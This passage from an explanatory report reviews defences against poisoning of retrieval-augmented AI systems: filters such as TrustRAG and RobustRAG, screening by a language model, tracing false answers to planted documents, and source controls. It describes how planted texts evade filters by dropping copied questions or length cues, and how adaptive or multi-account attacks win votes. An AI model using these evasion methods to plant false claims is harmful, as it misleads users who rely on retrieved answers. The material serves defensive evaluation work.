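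Kumar and Sahaym then removed these cues while keeping the false claims. RAGuard, a filter that checks for odd wording and unusual similarity to the question, had missed 19% of PoisonedRAG texts. It missed 76% once the copied question was removed from them, and the retriever still found 93% of the texts. TrustRAG's grouping step had caught every planted text in a medical collection, but it missed 83% once their length no longer stood out. Zhou and colleagues say they left the question out of their planted texts, but Kumar and Sahaym found no option for this in the released attack code.

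Two of the filters also removed many clean passages. Averaged over four collections, TrustRAG's grouping step removed 24% of them, and a contradiction check based on ReliabilityRAG removed 42%. RAGDefender, another filter based on grouping, removed only 6%. The contradiction check took about 7.3 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.1 seconds for TrustRAG's grouping step.

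Kumar and Sahaym also trained their own filter, but an attacker who knew how it worked got 98% of planted documents past it. They advise against treating the filter as a defence.

The way researchers score answers can change which defence looks best. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) adapted TrustRAG and RobustRAG to run on the same saved search results, with Llama 3 8B as the main model. On HotpotQA with one planted text per question, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs both with and without TrustRAG. A language model used as a judge rated 35 outputs from the undefended system as endorsing the false answer, compared with 11 from TrustRAG. Many TrustRAG answers mentioned the false claim to question it. On the 79 questions that allowed a direct comparison, the RobustRAG version endorsed the false answer 38% of the time and TrustRAG 11%.

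### Screening by a language model

An operator can ask a language model to inspect each passage before another model uses it. The CorruptRAG tests showed that this works well when the planted text contains a command. It works poorly when the text states a falsehood as plain fact, because the screening model, like a reader who doesn't know the subject, has difficulty recognizing that the statement is false.

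Telling the answering model to be careful is simpler but may make matters worse. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, with one planted text per question. Other wordings and newer models may do better, but operators should test such an instruction before relying on it.

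*TriShieldRAG* combines screening at entry, ranking by trust, and a comparison of answers from three different language models. On the full Natural Questions corpus, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%. Attacks adapted to the defense succeeded more often. Three models that read the same false page may well agree on the same false answer, and the paper found that the layers could fail together because they relied on the same retrieved evidence.

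### Tracing a bad answer

When someone reports a false answer, the operator can try to find and delete the document that caused it. This requires a log of what the system retrieved, because the index may have changed since.

A simple way to trace a false claim to a retrieved passage is to remove each passage in turn and generate the answer again. If the claim disappears when passage seven is missing, passage seven is probably the source. With ten passages this takes ten more model calls, which is practical for investigating a complaint but not for every question.

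Removing one passage at a time fails to identify the source of a false answer if two planted passages make the same claim, because either one is enough to keep the answer. The operator can then give the model each passage alone and see which ones produce the claim. Dahal and Xiong used similar tests to study attacks, although they already knew which passages they had planted. They also built texts that work only in combination with a genuine passage. Removing either passage makes the false answer disappear, so the removal test can't show which one was planted.

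Researchers have built tracing systems, including RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, and report false-positive rates for both. RAGOrigin's evaluation covered 15 attacks, but Kumar and Sahaym found that all 500 planted texts in its data contained the target question and none of the 9,500 clean texts did. A plain text search for the question would have separated them perfectly, so this test provides little evidence about tracing an ordinary spam page.

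Tracing a bad answer back to the document that caused it is most useful when that document affects many questions, because one complaint can lead the operator to remove it for everyone. Tracing can't undo answers people have already received.

### Control of sources

The operator can also restrict who supplies the documents. This doesn't require software to tell true claims from false ones, but each restriction excludes something users want.

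| Control | How it limits spam | How spam can still get in | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of trusted sources | Only approved sites or authors can appear in the results | Someone hacks or edits an approved site | Forum advice, small companies and new publications |
| Provenance records | The operator can delete everything that one account added | The spammer opens new accounts | Anonymous tips, and old files with no known author |
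| Separate public and internal indexes | Public pages can't displace internal files | A support ticket or shared file enters the internal index | Answers that combine a manual with customers' experience |
| Limit per author | One author can't fill the results | The spammer uses many accounts | Depth on subjects where one expert wrote most of the pages |
| Delay before use | Moderators have time to delete spam | The spammer waits | News, price changes and product recalls |

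Lists of trusted sources suit medical guidance or a company's own procedures, where a wrong answer is harmful and good sources are few. They are much less suitable for restaurant tips because they exclude first-hand accounts. The Cornell Tech blocking test could easily have missed this loss. Even trusted sites aren't always safe, because scammers have planted false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university sites.

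A provenance record should show which account added a document and when. Kumar and Sahaym assume that an attacker can write anything in the document, including a false author's name, so the system has to take the identity from the login. Some systems also give each source a trust score that changes with experience, but an attacker may try to lower the scores of honest sources. There is little evidence that such scores work. Kumar and Sahaym built one, but the source labels in their test data revealed which texts were planted, so they don't count it as a detection result.

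A vote like RobustRAG's is more useful with a limit on passages per author. RobustRAG counts passages, so one person who controls six of the ten can win. If the system accepts only one passage per author for each question, the attacker needs six accounts. Those are hard to get in a company where every account belongs to a known employee, but much easier to get on the open web, where accounts are often free and domains are cheap.

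A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check. A one-day delay would have stopped the Chinese tool Doubao from citing a GEO vendor's posts within an hour. It would not have stopped chatbots from recommending the invented deodorant three weeks after its website went up. An operator could apply the delay only to new accounts and let established news sites through at once.

### Citations and warnings

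Citations let readers check an answer, but few seem to do so. Most of the 48 shoppers in the Google AI Mode study didn't click on anything, though people may check more carefully when they ask about a medicine or a bank. A citation also doesn't show that the page supports the answer. Perplexity often linked to the Fudan team's articles without repeating any of their invented details.

Warnings reach people who never click a link, but only if the system detects the problem. Few of the risky answers in Podqi's shopping test included a warning. The test did not track what shoppers did next, so it gives no evidence that the warnings worked.

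The position of a warning probably matters too, since many readers would miss doubts that appear only in the sixth paragraph, as Meta AI's did. Dahal and Xiong reviewed 20 cases in which the false claim appeared only after they switched TrustRAG on. In 14 of them the answer questioned or rejected the claim, so they did not count these as false answers introduced by the defence. Someone who skims such an answer for a name or a phone number could still pick out the false one. Omitting an unverified phone number would be safer than printing it with a caution.

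Citations can help even if few readers open them. Suppose a spam page affects 7,500 answers a day, like the kettle document in the earlier example, and one reader in a hundred opens the source. Then 75 people a day see the page, and a complaint from any of them gives the operator a document to investigate.
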